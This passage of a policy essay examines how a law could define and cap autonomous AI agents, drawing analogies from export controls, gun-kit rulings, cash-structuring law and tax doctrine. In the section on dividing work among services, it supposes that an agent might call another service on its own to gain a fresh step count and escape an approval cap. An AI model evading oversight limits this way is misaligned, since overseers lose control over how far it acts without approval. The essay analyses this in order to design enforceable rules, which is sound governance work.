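European governments have continued to license such sales. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU members for their export records, and about half replied. Quartz (2026) reported in May that at least six had licensed exports of surveillance tools to two dozen or more governments with records of persecuting dissidents. The tools included intrusion software and interception systems for telephone networks. Bulgaria, for example, licensed exports to Azerbaijan in 2022 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), which Human Rights Watch published in June, covers Bulgarian licences from 2018 to 2023.

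The Bulgarian ministry replied that it has "zero tolerance for abuses", and the European Commission said member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions", according to The Record. Human Rights Watch couldn't get any records for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether Bulgaria has become stricter. The group says published reports are too vague to show whether the EU's rules work, and it blames the Commission's guidelines for this.

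Those rules already take purpose into account. Since 2021, EU exporters who become aware that an unlisted surveillance product is likely to be used in human rights violations have had to seek approval to export it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that this control had been little used. Ten member states have since added their own requirements for unlisted products, according to a 2026 note by the law firm Wikborg Rein.

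SIPRI does credit export controls and sanctions with "significant results" against the spread of spyware, but it adds that software can cross borders electronically, so licensing authorities need skills, such as digital forensics, that they may lack. A voluntary code drawn up through the Pall Mall Process, an international initiative launched in 2024, commits its supporters to use export controls on commercial hacking tools. Yet *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) found in March that national officials still lacked guidance on how to do so, more than 12 years after the members agreed on the definition.

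### Applying the lessons to AI agents

Like ControlAI's list of precursor skills, the 2013 definition did not distinguish authorised security testing from an attack. The American licence exception is a better model for a law on agents, because it depends on whether the owner of the affected system agreed and whether the seller had reason to know otherwise.

That model would be harder to apply to a product with millions of users. A spyware company has a small number of government customers and can find out what each wants. The developer of a popular agent can be sure that some subscribers will misuse it but usually can't tell which ones. If general awareness of misuse counted as "reason to know", the developer could not sell the agent at all, and if only knowledge about a particular customer counted, the developer would have an incentive not to investigate its customers. A statute would need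 to specify what checks a seller must make.

A ban also lacks the flexibility that made the export control workable. Officials could soften an over-broad licence requirement with general licences and exceptions, but a court applying a criminal prohibition would have to convict or acquit based on its wording. The legislature could let an agency grant exemptions, but Italy used similar discretion to let Hacking Team sell to Egypt. Publishing each exemption, with the customer and the reason, would at least make exemptions easier to challenge.

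Corrections have to come much faster for AI. Wassenaar members needed four years to amend their text, and the American control took effect more than eight years after the original agreement. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 130.8 days, they would double about 11 times in four years. Some of the delay was avoidable. Wolf observed that security specialists and export officials understood the terms differently. The Commerce Department discovered this only after the United States had agreed to them. Before voting, a legislature could publish its definition of a prohibited agent and ask developers which of their products it covers.

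The export control covers the systems used to operate spyware, but not the intrusion software itself. An AI law could similarly regulate the scaffolds that direct trained models without regulating the models.

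## Agents built by adding software to a permitted model

The leading models of 2026 work well in very simple scaffolds that anyone can download, so an ordinary customer may be the one who turns a lawful model into a prohibited agent. Regulating scaffolds but not models would make most sense if the scaffold supplied most of an agent's ability, which was a reasonable guess in 2023.

### What each part of a scaffold adds

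Engineers often call a scaffold a harness. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) notes that the harness's code runs the loop and also determines how the agent recovers from errors. Most parts of a scaffold raise one or two of the four dimensions.

| Part | What it adds | Dimension it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | The model sees the result of one step before choosing the next | Horizon, and autonomy if nobody approves the steps |
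| Tools | Ways to search, pay, send email or run code | Scope |
| Memory | Notes that outlast a single call or job | Persistence, and horizon on long jobs |
| Schedule | Jobs that start without a new request | Persistence and autonomy |
| Parallel copies | Many instances working at once | None directly |

The last row shows a gap in the four dimensions, which describe one system at a time. A hundred copies of the base purchasing assistant have the same profile as one copy, although together they could buy a wholesaler's entire stock. To cover this case, a statute has to limit the number of copies separately or count them all as one system.

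### Gains with the model held fixed

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave an early estimate of how much such additions improve a model. If a model trained with *C* operations does as well with an addition as a plain model trained with *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For LATS, an agent scaffold, the gain was more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, although LATS cost about 80 times as much to run. On that test, a scaffolded model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match a plain one trained with 10²⁶. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. They took the results from other researchers' papers and did not have high confidence in any single figure. The models are also now long out of date.

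Later experiments change the scaffold and keep the model the same. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software repair scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues ran five current models in four scaffolds on several benchmarks, including 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Task | Model | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Source |
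|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (PI) | 57.1% (OpenHands) | Li and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% (OpenHands) | 60.3% (PI) | Li and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Kimi K3 | 11.1% (PI) | 28.6% (openJiuwen) | Li and colleagues |

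These differences are large, but no scaffold is best for every model. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude got its highest score with OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra got its lowest. Some of the differences have mundane causes. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs were stuck waiting for a command that never finished. OpenHands ends a run when the same action fails several times, which stopped 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi's.

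Agentless, which produced the higher score with GPT-4o, follows a fixed sequence of steps and has no autonomous loop. This result suggests that ability does not always rise with autonomy.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new problems or only solve the same ones more reliably. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the scaffold around a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. On LawBench, where the model had to identify the criminal charges in a case, its success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points. But when given 64 attempts at each of 100 cases, the model solved 53 at least once with the original scaffold and 56 with the improved one. Most of the gain therefore came from cases the model could already solve some of the time.

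The results were different when the model had to look things up. On one question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold for another model, Qwen3-8B, searched for the question a second time and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

Several coding studies found that the choice of scaffold made much less difference. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), it changed the success rate by at most eight points, but the cost by up to 40-fold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in success across 642 tasks to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The low figure for the model suggests that the models tested were fairly close in ability, so this result shouldn't be given too much weight. *Built on Broken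 Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a core of about 100 lines of code, with three fuller ones. None of the three raised the success rate of any of the four models tested, and one cut a model's rate by 29 points.

A model needs a scaffold to run even a single command. The coding studies compare one scaffold with another, and they suggest that a short, generic one is often enough. A law aimed at elaborate agent frameworks would therefore miss some of the most effective agents.

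### How much of the agent is already in the model

The same survey gives a rough idea of how far the balance has moved. In mini-SWE-agent, changing only the model, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. Three scaffolds around Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a much narrower range than GPT-4o's.

Recent models also do work that a scaffold's author once had to program. Li and colleagues examined 192 failures during Terminal-Bench runs, such as a command that returned an error, and found that the model itself started the response in 180 of them. PI has no time limit for commands, and GPT-6 Astra made up for this by setting its own limits on most of the commands it ran there.

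Some agent behaviour comes from training inside scaffolds. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a system that trains a model by reinforcement learning while it works in an existing scaffold. Training raised the model's score by 22.6 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, plausibly because the model had already learned to work there. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to do without a scaffold what a model of the same size does with one. If this works outside the puzzles used in the experiments, agent behaviour could move into the model's weights, where an inspector reading the scaffold's code would not see it.

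Scaffolds still help the best models with unfamiliar work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules players must discover, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that control procedures written for the benchmark improved results even with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an agent's abilities can't be cleanly divided into those that come from training and those that come from the scaffold, because the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another.

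A company that has trained its model on thousands of multi-step jobs with tools can't easily defend itself by claiming that it merely sells a text generator and that customers turn it into an agent, because its training records would be evidence against that. But the same model can also be used for ordinary tasks such as translating letters, and most customers who use it that way have never built an agent.

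### Who makes the agent

Suppose a company sells access to a permitted model, and a programmer publishes a 100-line loop that connects any model to any tool. A café owner downloads the loop, connects it to the model, gives it her bank card and tells it to keep the café stocked as cheaply as possible until further notice. If the law prohibits agents that can pay without approval and have no end date, only she has made one. The company supplied a lawful service, and the programmer's code does nothing until somebody adds a model and a goal.

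Osmond and Jego argue that the EU AI Act cannot handle agents built this way. The Act divides duties between a provider, who develops a system, and a deployer, who uses it. They say this division breaks down when a deployer runs an openly released model in a loop and connects it to a live database. Article 25 partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a deployer who changes a system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties, so it probably doesn't cover somebody who builds a shopping agent at home.

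A ban could place duties on four parties: the model's maker, the scaffold's author, the host that runs the model on its computers, and the operator who sets the goal and starts the agent. The maker of a closed model is often also its host.

| Party | What it controls | A duty it could perform | If the weights are openly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training and the terms of access | Test the model in several strong scaffolds | Can act only before release |
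| Scaffold author | Default settings | Turn on approvals, caps and logs by default | No change, since users can delete the defaults anyway |
| Host | Whether each call runs | Look for long unattended jobs and stop them | Works for rented computers but not for the operator's own |
| Operator | Goal, tools, accounts and approvals | Not run a prohibited agent, and keep logs | No change, but may be the only party left to act against |

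The operator is the natural target of the prohibition, because only the operator knows the agent's goal, its tools and who approves its actions. But operators are numerous, hard to find and often unaware of the law, so a ban that depended on catching them one at a time would stop very few agents.

The host is better placed to enforce the rule. In a typical scaffold, each call to the model includes the list of tools and the record so far, so the host can see when a call repeats the previous one with a new result added. It usually can't see whether a person approved the step between calls, or whether a tool named "submit order" spends real money. The law could require scaffolds to send evidence of approval with each call, but an operator could fake it. An operator could also divide the calls among several hosts so that no host saw the whole job.

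Legal duties on scaffold authors would achieve the least, because the code is short and a model can improve it. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model studies its own failures, proposes changes to its scaffold and keeps those that pass a set of tests. It isn't obvious who counts as the author of a scaffold when a model has written half of it.

Once a model is openly released, anyone with a suitable computer can run it outside the host's control, so the maker's duty to test it beforehand matters much more. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one known to be dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

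The newer experiments give some idea of how large the buffer must be. A maker that tested Claude Opus 5 only in PI would have recorded 30% on Terminal-Bench 4, but a user could get 57% by choosing OpenHands. Many attempts at each task would reveal much of the hidden ability, as the LawBench result suggests, but not all of it, because correct answers to the film question rose from none in 128 attempts to 122.

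### Gun kits and "readily be converted"

Some companies might sell an agent that is complete except for one last step, which they leave to the customer. For example, a kit could contain a model, a loop that runs it repeatedly, and connections to banks and shops, with an approval screen that the customer can turn off in the settings. The Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned American companies that sold guns in a similar way, as kits for the buyer to finish.

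The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold a licence, keep sales records and run background checks, and it requires gun makers to put serial numbers on their guns. It defines a firearm as any weapon, "including a starter gun", that fires a projectile by an explosion, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Some companies sold kits of parts without following these requirements, on the theory that a kit is not a firearm. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule covering kits that a buyer could readily complete. Sellers and hobbyists challenged the rule, arguing that the Act covered no kits at all.

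The challengers lost by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, split the definition into two requirements. The product must be a weapon, and it must fire or be readily convertible to do so. On the first, he observed that people often call a man-made object by its name before it is finished, if its purpose is clear. Someone who buys a table from IKEA, for example, calls it a table while it is still in the box. The kit in the case was called "Buy Build Shoot", which made its purpose clear.

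For the second requirement, he compared kits with starter guns, which an untrained person can convert to fire bullets in less than an hour with a common power tool. Congress had named starter guns in the Act, so he reasoned that a kit that took no more time, skill or equipment must also count. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes.

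In an AI statute, the words "readily modified" alone would cover nearly every capable model, as would "can easily be modified" in the Sanders–Casar bill. Gorsuch's first requirement would narrow that coverage considerably, because the product would already have to be an agent, finished or not. The shopping kit with the removable approval screen would qualify because its purpose is obvious, but the bare model probably would not. The government accepted a similar limit when it told the Court that this part of the Act does not cover triggers or barrels sold separately.

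A drafter could also name in the statute one example of a product that counts, such as an agent whose user can turn off approvals in the settings menu. Courts could then compare other products with that example instead of deciding in the abstract what "readily" means.

The Court did not say where the line falls. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and left the harder kits for later cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried that honest sellers might not know which side of the line they were on. He was somewhat reassured that most of the penalties apply only to people who know their conduct is unlawful. A similar requirement would protect the café owner, but it would also protect operators who deliberately avoided finding out whether their conduct was unlawful.

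In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the same rule was unconstitutionally vague and violated the right to bear arms, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reported. The ATF's test for "readily" weighs eight factors, including time, expertise and expense, but sets no threshold for any of them. O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition", according to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. His order protects only the parties who sued, and the Supreme Court had not considered either constitutional question. Still, a list of factors with no thresholds or examples is a risky model for a criminal ban on AI agents.

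The comparison with gun kits fails in several ways. A gun kit has one purpose, whereas the model in the café owner's agent also translates letters. The "Buy Build Shoot" kit came in one box from one seller, who could run a background check, but the café owner got her parts from strangers who had never heard of each other. A broad reading would also restrict AI kits more severely, because a kit that counts as a prohibited agent can't be sold at all, whereas one that counts as a firearm can still be sold with a serial number.

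Conversion is also less predictable for software. Anyone who finishes the pistol kit correctly gets much the same pistol, but the same model can be nearly twice as successful in one scaffold as in another, so a court would have to decide which scaffold to assume. Software conversion is also easier to undo. The café owner can delete the loop in a second, leaving only a lawful model and a bank card, while a finished pistol remains for the police to find.

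## Dividing an agent's work among separately permitted services

The café owner's agent consists of one model and one loop, so an inspector who finds it can at least examine the whole thing. The owner could get the same result by renting the parts from different companies. One service plans what to buy, another stores the notes, a third places the orders and a fourth checks the deliveries. A law against agents that can pay without approval and have no end date would permit all four, because the planning service runs indefinitely but can't pay, and the ordering service can pay but finishes each job in minutes.

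### Sixty steps under a cap of twenty

Suppose a law caps every AI service at 20 consecutive steps without approval. The planner spends 20 steps reading stock records and comparing prices, then passes a shopping list to the buyer. The buyer spends 20 steps placing orders and passes the receipts to the checker, which spends another 20 comparing them with the deliveries and writing to suppliers about mistakes. The café's agent has taken 60 steps without anyone's approval, but each company's log records only 20, which is within the cap.

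The checker can send its findings back to the planner, which then starts a new count. Ten rounds of 60 steps each make 600 steps. The total grows even faster if each service calls several others. If a call to another service counts as one step, the first service can use its 20 steps to call 20 services, each of which can call 20 more. If those 400 services also take 20 steps each, the total is 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 steps, and no service has exceeded its cap.

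Dividing work among agents can also hide an ability from an inspector who tests each agent separately. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four agents that write a financial report. Agent A coordinates, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures and D runs code to analyse trends. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) also describes groups of agents that outperform their individual members.

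Tomašev and colleagues think human-level general intelligence might first appear in such a network, possibly without anyone noticing. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for clusters of agents that keep working together. That could help a regulator decide what to investigate, but the planner's developer couldn't use it to determine whether the planner is legal.

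### Ordinary software has the same structure

An online order passes through a shop, a fraud checker, a payment company and a courier's booking system. The work is divided this way because specialists are often cheaper or better, not to escape a law. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same economics to produce large numbers of specialised agents. To an outsider, the café's services would look much like the shop's, with one company finishing a short job and another starting the next.

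Drexler considers this structure a basic feature of capable systems. He points out that companies divide work among chemists, engineers and accountants because their fields overlap so little. One of his examples is a translation system in which one component sends fragments of a sentence to a few "experts" out of thousands. The experts began as identical small networks and specialised during training.

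A strict aggregation rule would treat all the services that contribute to a job as one system and apply the 20-step cap to their combined steps. Drexler's cancer project would break that rule almost immediately, even though it is the arrangement that a ban on agents was supposed to protect. He leaves the main decisions to people, but he also argues that human guidance can stay outside the fast inner loop of AI research, where services might call each other thousands of times between human decisions.

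It would also encourage developers to merge their services. A single model can do much of its planning internally, with no steps an inspector could count, while separate services have to send each other messages. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system because overseers can watch and restrict what passes between them.

But Drexler warns that coupled services could still develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of how to avoid it. A legislature therefore can't exempt a system just because it is made of services.

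### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, each of which is lawful by itself. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to divide a transaction this way "for the purpose of evading" the report. The offence applies even if the deposits are spread across several banks, because it covers dealings with "one or more" of them. It also covers people who assist or attempt the division. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

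Prosecutors need evidence of purpose as well as a pattern of deposits, and they had plenty of it against Waldemar Ratzlaf. He owed a Reno casino $160,000 from an evening of blackjack and returned with $100,000 in cash. Pomeroy-Murphy recounts in a summary of *Ratzlaf v. United States* that a casino employee told Ratzlaf about the reporting rules for casinos and banks. He then bought cashier's checks at local banks, each for less than $10,000.

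The Supreme Court nevertheless reversed his conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the majority, which considered structuring "not inevitably nefarious", held that the government had to prove he knew structuring itself was illegal. Congress responded by deleting the willfulness requirement, according to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*. The government must still prove that a defendant intended to evade the reporting requirement, and it is hard to intend that without knowing the requirement exists.

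The law's best-known failure was in how it was enforced. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Institute for Justice's *Treasury Inspector General* (2017) reported that the money was legally obtained in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where its source could be determined. In 231 cases, the audit found a legal source and no tax violation, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). The IRS had seized $17.3 million in those cases, an average of about $75,000 per case.

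In about a third of cases, the owners gave an innocent reason for their small deposits, such as an insurance requirement or fear of robbery. The inspector general found no evidence that the IRS had tried to check these explanations. Investigators acted on the deposits because they were easier to see than the owners' purpose. The IRS changed its policy in 2014 to pursue legally sourced money only in exceptional circumstances, but the audit found some mishandling continued.

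Inspectors of AI services should pay more attention to what an assistant does after it stops than to how close it came to the cap. An assistant that stops at step 19 and asks its user for approval serves the law's purpose, but one that stops there and passes the job to a service with a fresh count escapes the cap. Inspectors would also be tempted to treat closeness to the cap as evidence of evasion, because a row of 20-step jobs looks as suspicious as a row of $9,000 deposits.

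### Combining steps in tax law

Under the step-transaction doctrine, a tax court treats formally separate steps as one transaction if they belong together in substance, even if no one has committed a crime. The Tax Court set out three tests in *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, reproduced by GiftLaw, and meeting any one of them is enough to combine the steps.

- *Binding commitment*: when the first step took place, was someone already bound to take the later one?
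- *End result*: did the parties plan the steps from the outset as parts of a single transaction?
- *Interdependence*: would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?

The Klauer family's company owned 2,581 acres near Taos, New Mexico, and sold them in stages to a conservation charity between 2001 and 2003. It claimed charitable deductions for selling land below its value on the date of sale. The IRS argued that the stages were really one sale, agreed in January 2001. The land was then worth $15 million, the amount the charity eventually paid, so there would have been no gift to deduct.

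The IRS lost on all three tests. The charity depended on money from Congress that might never arrive, and buying one parcel did not oblige it to buy the next. Each parcel was useful alone. The company had insisted that the first parcel lie on the edge of the property so that the charity would not own a block in the middle if it stopped buying. The court relied on contracts, funding and the parties' behaviour, which are much easier to document than a state of mind.

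The three tests give different answers in the café example. The binding-commitment test is not met, because the planner's company has no contract with the buyer's. The end-result test is met, because the owner wanted a stocked café from the start, but anyone who orders a book online and expects several companies to deliver it would also meet it. The interdependence test is the most useful because it distinguishes a shopping list, which has some value even if the owner places the orders herself, from a file that only records where the next copy of the same agent should resume, which would be of no use to her.

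The step-transaction doctrine's main failing is that it is unpredictable. The Tax Court acknowledged that there is "no universally accepted test" for when to apply it. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), a lower court treated the sale of a note and a $24 million payment as a single transaction. The appeals court vacated the decision because the judge had mixed the doctrine with a separate rule on economic substance.

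That separate rule, now in the tax code, requires a transaction to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and to have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied it to "Project Soy", a four-step plan carried out by the telecommunications company Liberty Global. The company argued that each step complied with the tax code. The majority judged the four "tightly integrated" steps together and denied the tax benefit, according to Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026).

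An AI company would probably make the same argument about its services, so the ruling is encouraging for a drafter. But Liberty Global had admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its position and had no substantial non-tax purpose, and few AI developers would admit that. The law firm Davis Polk thinks the decision gives little meaningful guidance and conflicts with a recent Tax Court opinion. In June, Liberty Global asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026).

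### Adding up companies with the same owner

Other rules combine companies that share an owner, regardless of motive. US sanctions, for example, automatically extend to a company if sanctioned people together own at least 50% of it. The evidence is a record of who owns the shares. An AI law could similarly count together the steps of services with the same owner, so that a developer couldn't gain 40 steps by setting up two subsidiaries.

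The known weakness of the sanctions rule is that its threshold measures ownership rather than control. A sanctioned businessman who cuts his stake from 51% to 49% can free the company from automatic blocking, even if the other shareholders still do what he says.

Ownership is also a poor guide to which services are working together. The café's planner, buyer and checker have unrelated owners, so a rule based on common ownership would miss them. A large developer's translation and mapping services have the same owner but may do unrelated work. Common ownership should therefore count only when the services are working on the same task, and then it adds little to a rule that counts steps across the task.

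### Four rules for AI services

Each job could carry a single budget of unapproved steps, shared by all the services that work on it. If the planner starts with 20 and uses 12, it passes the remaining eight to the buyer. If the buyer then calls two other services, it has to divide what is left between them. When the budget reaches zero, the work stops until a person approves more. Internet packets carry a similar limit, which stops them from circulating forever. Each router reduces the number by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero.

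This would stop both the 60-step chain and the 8,420-step tree at 20 steps. But the right number is hard to choose. If useful, harmless jobs often involve five services taking 20 steps each, the budget has to be at least 100. A single agent could then take all 100 steps itself, which the old cap would have prevented.

The statute must also prevent easy resets, such as having a person merely copy text from one service to the next. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues argue that hiring people for narrow jobs doesn't much change the nature of a group of agents if the agents still set the objectives and coordinate the work.

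**Attributing the steps to whoever sets the goal.** The café owner sets the goal, but she may have typed one sentence to the planner without knowing that three other companies would be involved. It would be fairer to hold the planner's company responsible if it accepted the goal and chose the other services, much as a builder answers for subcontractors. If she connected the services herself, she should be responsible.

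The rule doesn't settle cases in which nobody sets an overall goal. Tomašev and colleagues describe markets in which agents buy skills from one another without a coordinator, and in which many small decisions may together cause harm. They call this the "problem of many hands".

**Passing on duties with delegated work.** Senator Warner's bill would require some recipients of an agent's authority to owe the user the same duties as the agent. The duty to stop on request especially needs to pass to them. Otherwise, if the café owner switches off the planner while the buyer is working through its list, the buyer will keep placing orders. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any shutdown mechanism to track work that an agent has delegated.

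The drawback is that minor suppliers take on serious obligations. A company that only looks up postcodes could owe duties of loyalty and care to a café owner it has never heard of. The law could exempt services that neither choose actions nor pass work on, which would spare the postcode company but still cover the planner.

**The law could forbid arrangements made mainly to avoid it.** This anti-avoidance rule would resemble the structuring offence. The best evidence may be where the handovers occur. In the financial report example, Agent A sends the filings to Agent C because C can read them. If three copies of the same model hand over at exactly step 20 every time, the cap explains the division, since the copies all have the same skills. Covington expects tax officials to scrutinise companies' internal planning papers, and investigators could likewise read engineers' messages about the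 step counter. If the offence covers assistance, they could also pursue anyone who sells a tool for resetting the counter.

A careful developer could disguise the division by giving each copy a slightly different job. Unlike with cash deposits, the division could also happen without any person intending to avoid the law. An agent told to finish quickly might discover that calling another service gives it 20 more steps, and a rule about purpose might then not apply to anyone.

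The table compares a 20-step cap on each service with the two rules that would most directly limit division.

| Arrangement | Cap on each service | Budget for the whole task | Ban on deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, divided to escape the cap | Permitted | Stops at 20 steps | Prohibited |
| Three specialist services, chosen for price and quality | Permitted | Stops at 20 steps | Permitted |
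| Agent that calls another service on its own to gain steps | Permitted | Stops at 20 steps | Probably permitted |
| Research services whose staff approve the plan every 15 steps | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Unrelated agents that react to each other's prices | Permitted | Permitted, as there is no shared task | Permitted |

The budget catches more of the dangerous cases but also interrupts the specialist services, so the two rules work best with different consequences. Running out of budget should only pause the job. Criminal penalties should apply to people who deliberately falsify or reset the budget, because doing so is much better evidence of purpose than the length of the chain is.

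### Privacy and innocent developers

The buyer learns from its step budget that it has eight steps left, but not who set the goal or why. Privacy becomes a problem when a dishonest service passes on 20 steps instead of eight, because an inspector can catch this only by comparing records from several companies, which requires a common label for the task.

Anyone with access to those labels could tell that the same person had questioned a medical service, placed a pharmacy order and written to a divorce lawyer. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tamper-proof ledger of agents' actions, with each agent's identity tied to a legal owner, so that overseers can trace harm back through the chain. This ledger would make tracing much easier, but it would also hold a detailed record of people's private and commercial affairs. A less intrusive system would leave the records with each company and let officials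 link them only for a particular job, with a court's permission.

Automatic searches for suspicious chains of services would mostly flag legitimate jobs. Suppose a million jobs a day pass through several services and 100 of them are attempts to evade the law. A detector that catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs would flag 90 evasive jobs and 9,999 legitimate ones. If a flag only pauses a job until its user approves the next steps, most of the users wrongly flagged would lose a few seconds. If officials froze accounts on the same evidence, as the IRS did over suspicious cash deposits, those users would have to prove that they had an ordinary reason for using more than one service.

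## Where present coding, browsing and personal agents would fall

The café owner no longer has to assemble an agent from parts. OpenAI includes one in a $20-a-month subscription, and Meta offers one free. A legislature that defines prohibited agents now would also decide which of these products people may keep using.

### Five systems in late 2026

ChatGPT's Chat tab is the closest of the five to a plain AI service. The user asks a question, and the assistant searches the web if necessary, answers, and waits for the next message. MacRumors reported that in November 2026 OpenAI gave the tab a version of GPT-6.2 Sol adjusted for everyday conversation, which OpenAI says is better at finding information online.

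Coding agents write, run and change software on the user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. OpenAI's Codex now does much more than coding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen*, it can operate any app on a Mac with its own cursor, run several agents at once and keep working on a task for weeks.

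Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with an assistant that navigates websites for the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that once the assistant has a request, it works without approval, and users can't easily steer it until it finishes.

Personal agents take on tasks that may never end. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls its Dots "always-on agents built to handle everything". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a Dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock towards the user's goals and connects to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and requests a refund once the user agrees. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots previously required a $100 subscription.

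Meta's Muse is similar. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that remembers what its user cares about and keeps working after the user closes the app. It checks with the user before sending an email or buying anything.

The fifth system is a team of agents that a laboratory runs internally and does not sell. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some of the company's models can delegate work to other agents, which exchange messages. Suppose OpenAI sets several hundred agents running an unreleased model to work on one research problem for ten days.

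### The same five under three definitions

The architecture-based definition comes from Cohen and colleagues' ban on systems designed to plan for a goal over a long time horizon. We assume that "long" means a week or more and that all five systems are capable enough to count. The capability-based definition is the first test in the Sanders–Casar bill, which covers systems that surpass human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

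The conduct-based definition sets a cap of 20 consecutive actions without a person's approval. It counts only actions that change something outside the agent, such as editing a file or sending an email, so searching and reading don't count.

| System | Plans over a week or more | Surpasses people in most domains | Takes over 20 unapproved actions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Chat tab | Permitted, because it answers and stops | Arguably prohibited, if its model is as able as OpenAI's best | Permitted, because searches don't count |
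| Codex or Claude Code | Codex probably prohibited, because it can work for weeks; Claude Code depends on the job | Depends on the model | Claude Code permitted by default, but prohibited on long jobs with approvals off |
| Comet | Permitted, because it plans one errand at a time | Depends on the model | Prohibited on long jobs, because it doesn't stop for approval |
| Dots or Muse | Prohibited, because both pursue the user's continuing goals | Dots arguably prohibited on OpenAI's own description of its model; Muse unclear | Mostly permitted, because they ask before important actions |
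| Research team | Prohibited, because the job lasts ten days | Depends on the unreleased model | Prohibited, probably within minutes |

The architecture-based definition would ban two mass-market products, Dots and Muse, largely because of how their makers describe them. Meta advertises that Muse "turns long-term goals into action plans", which is nearly Cohen's definition, but it could delete that sentence without changing the software.

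Examining the model would not help much. OpenAI sends a Dot's tasks to several models, according to Forlini, and the company's newest releases include GPT-6.2 Sol, a version of which answers questions in the Chat tab. A Dot is a long-term planner mostly because of its scaffold, which includes its memory, its cloud computer and its standing permission to continue.

The capability-based definition could reach more customers, because it doesn't distinguish a chat assistant from an agent. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it likely marks the start of artificial general intelligence. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's description of that goal, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A prosecutor would certainly use that description as evidence. OpenAI could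 reply that economically valuable work is not the same as most cognitive domains, and that a launch announcement is not a test result.

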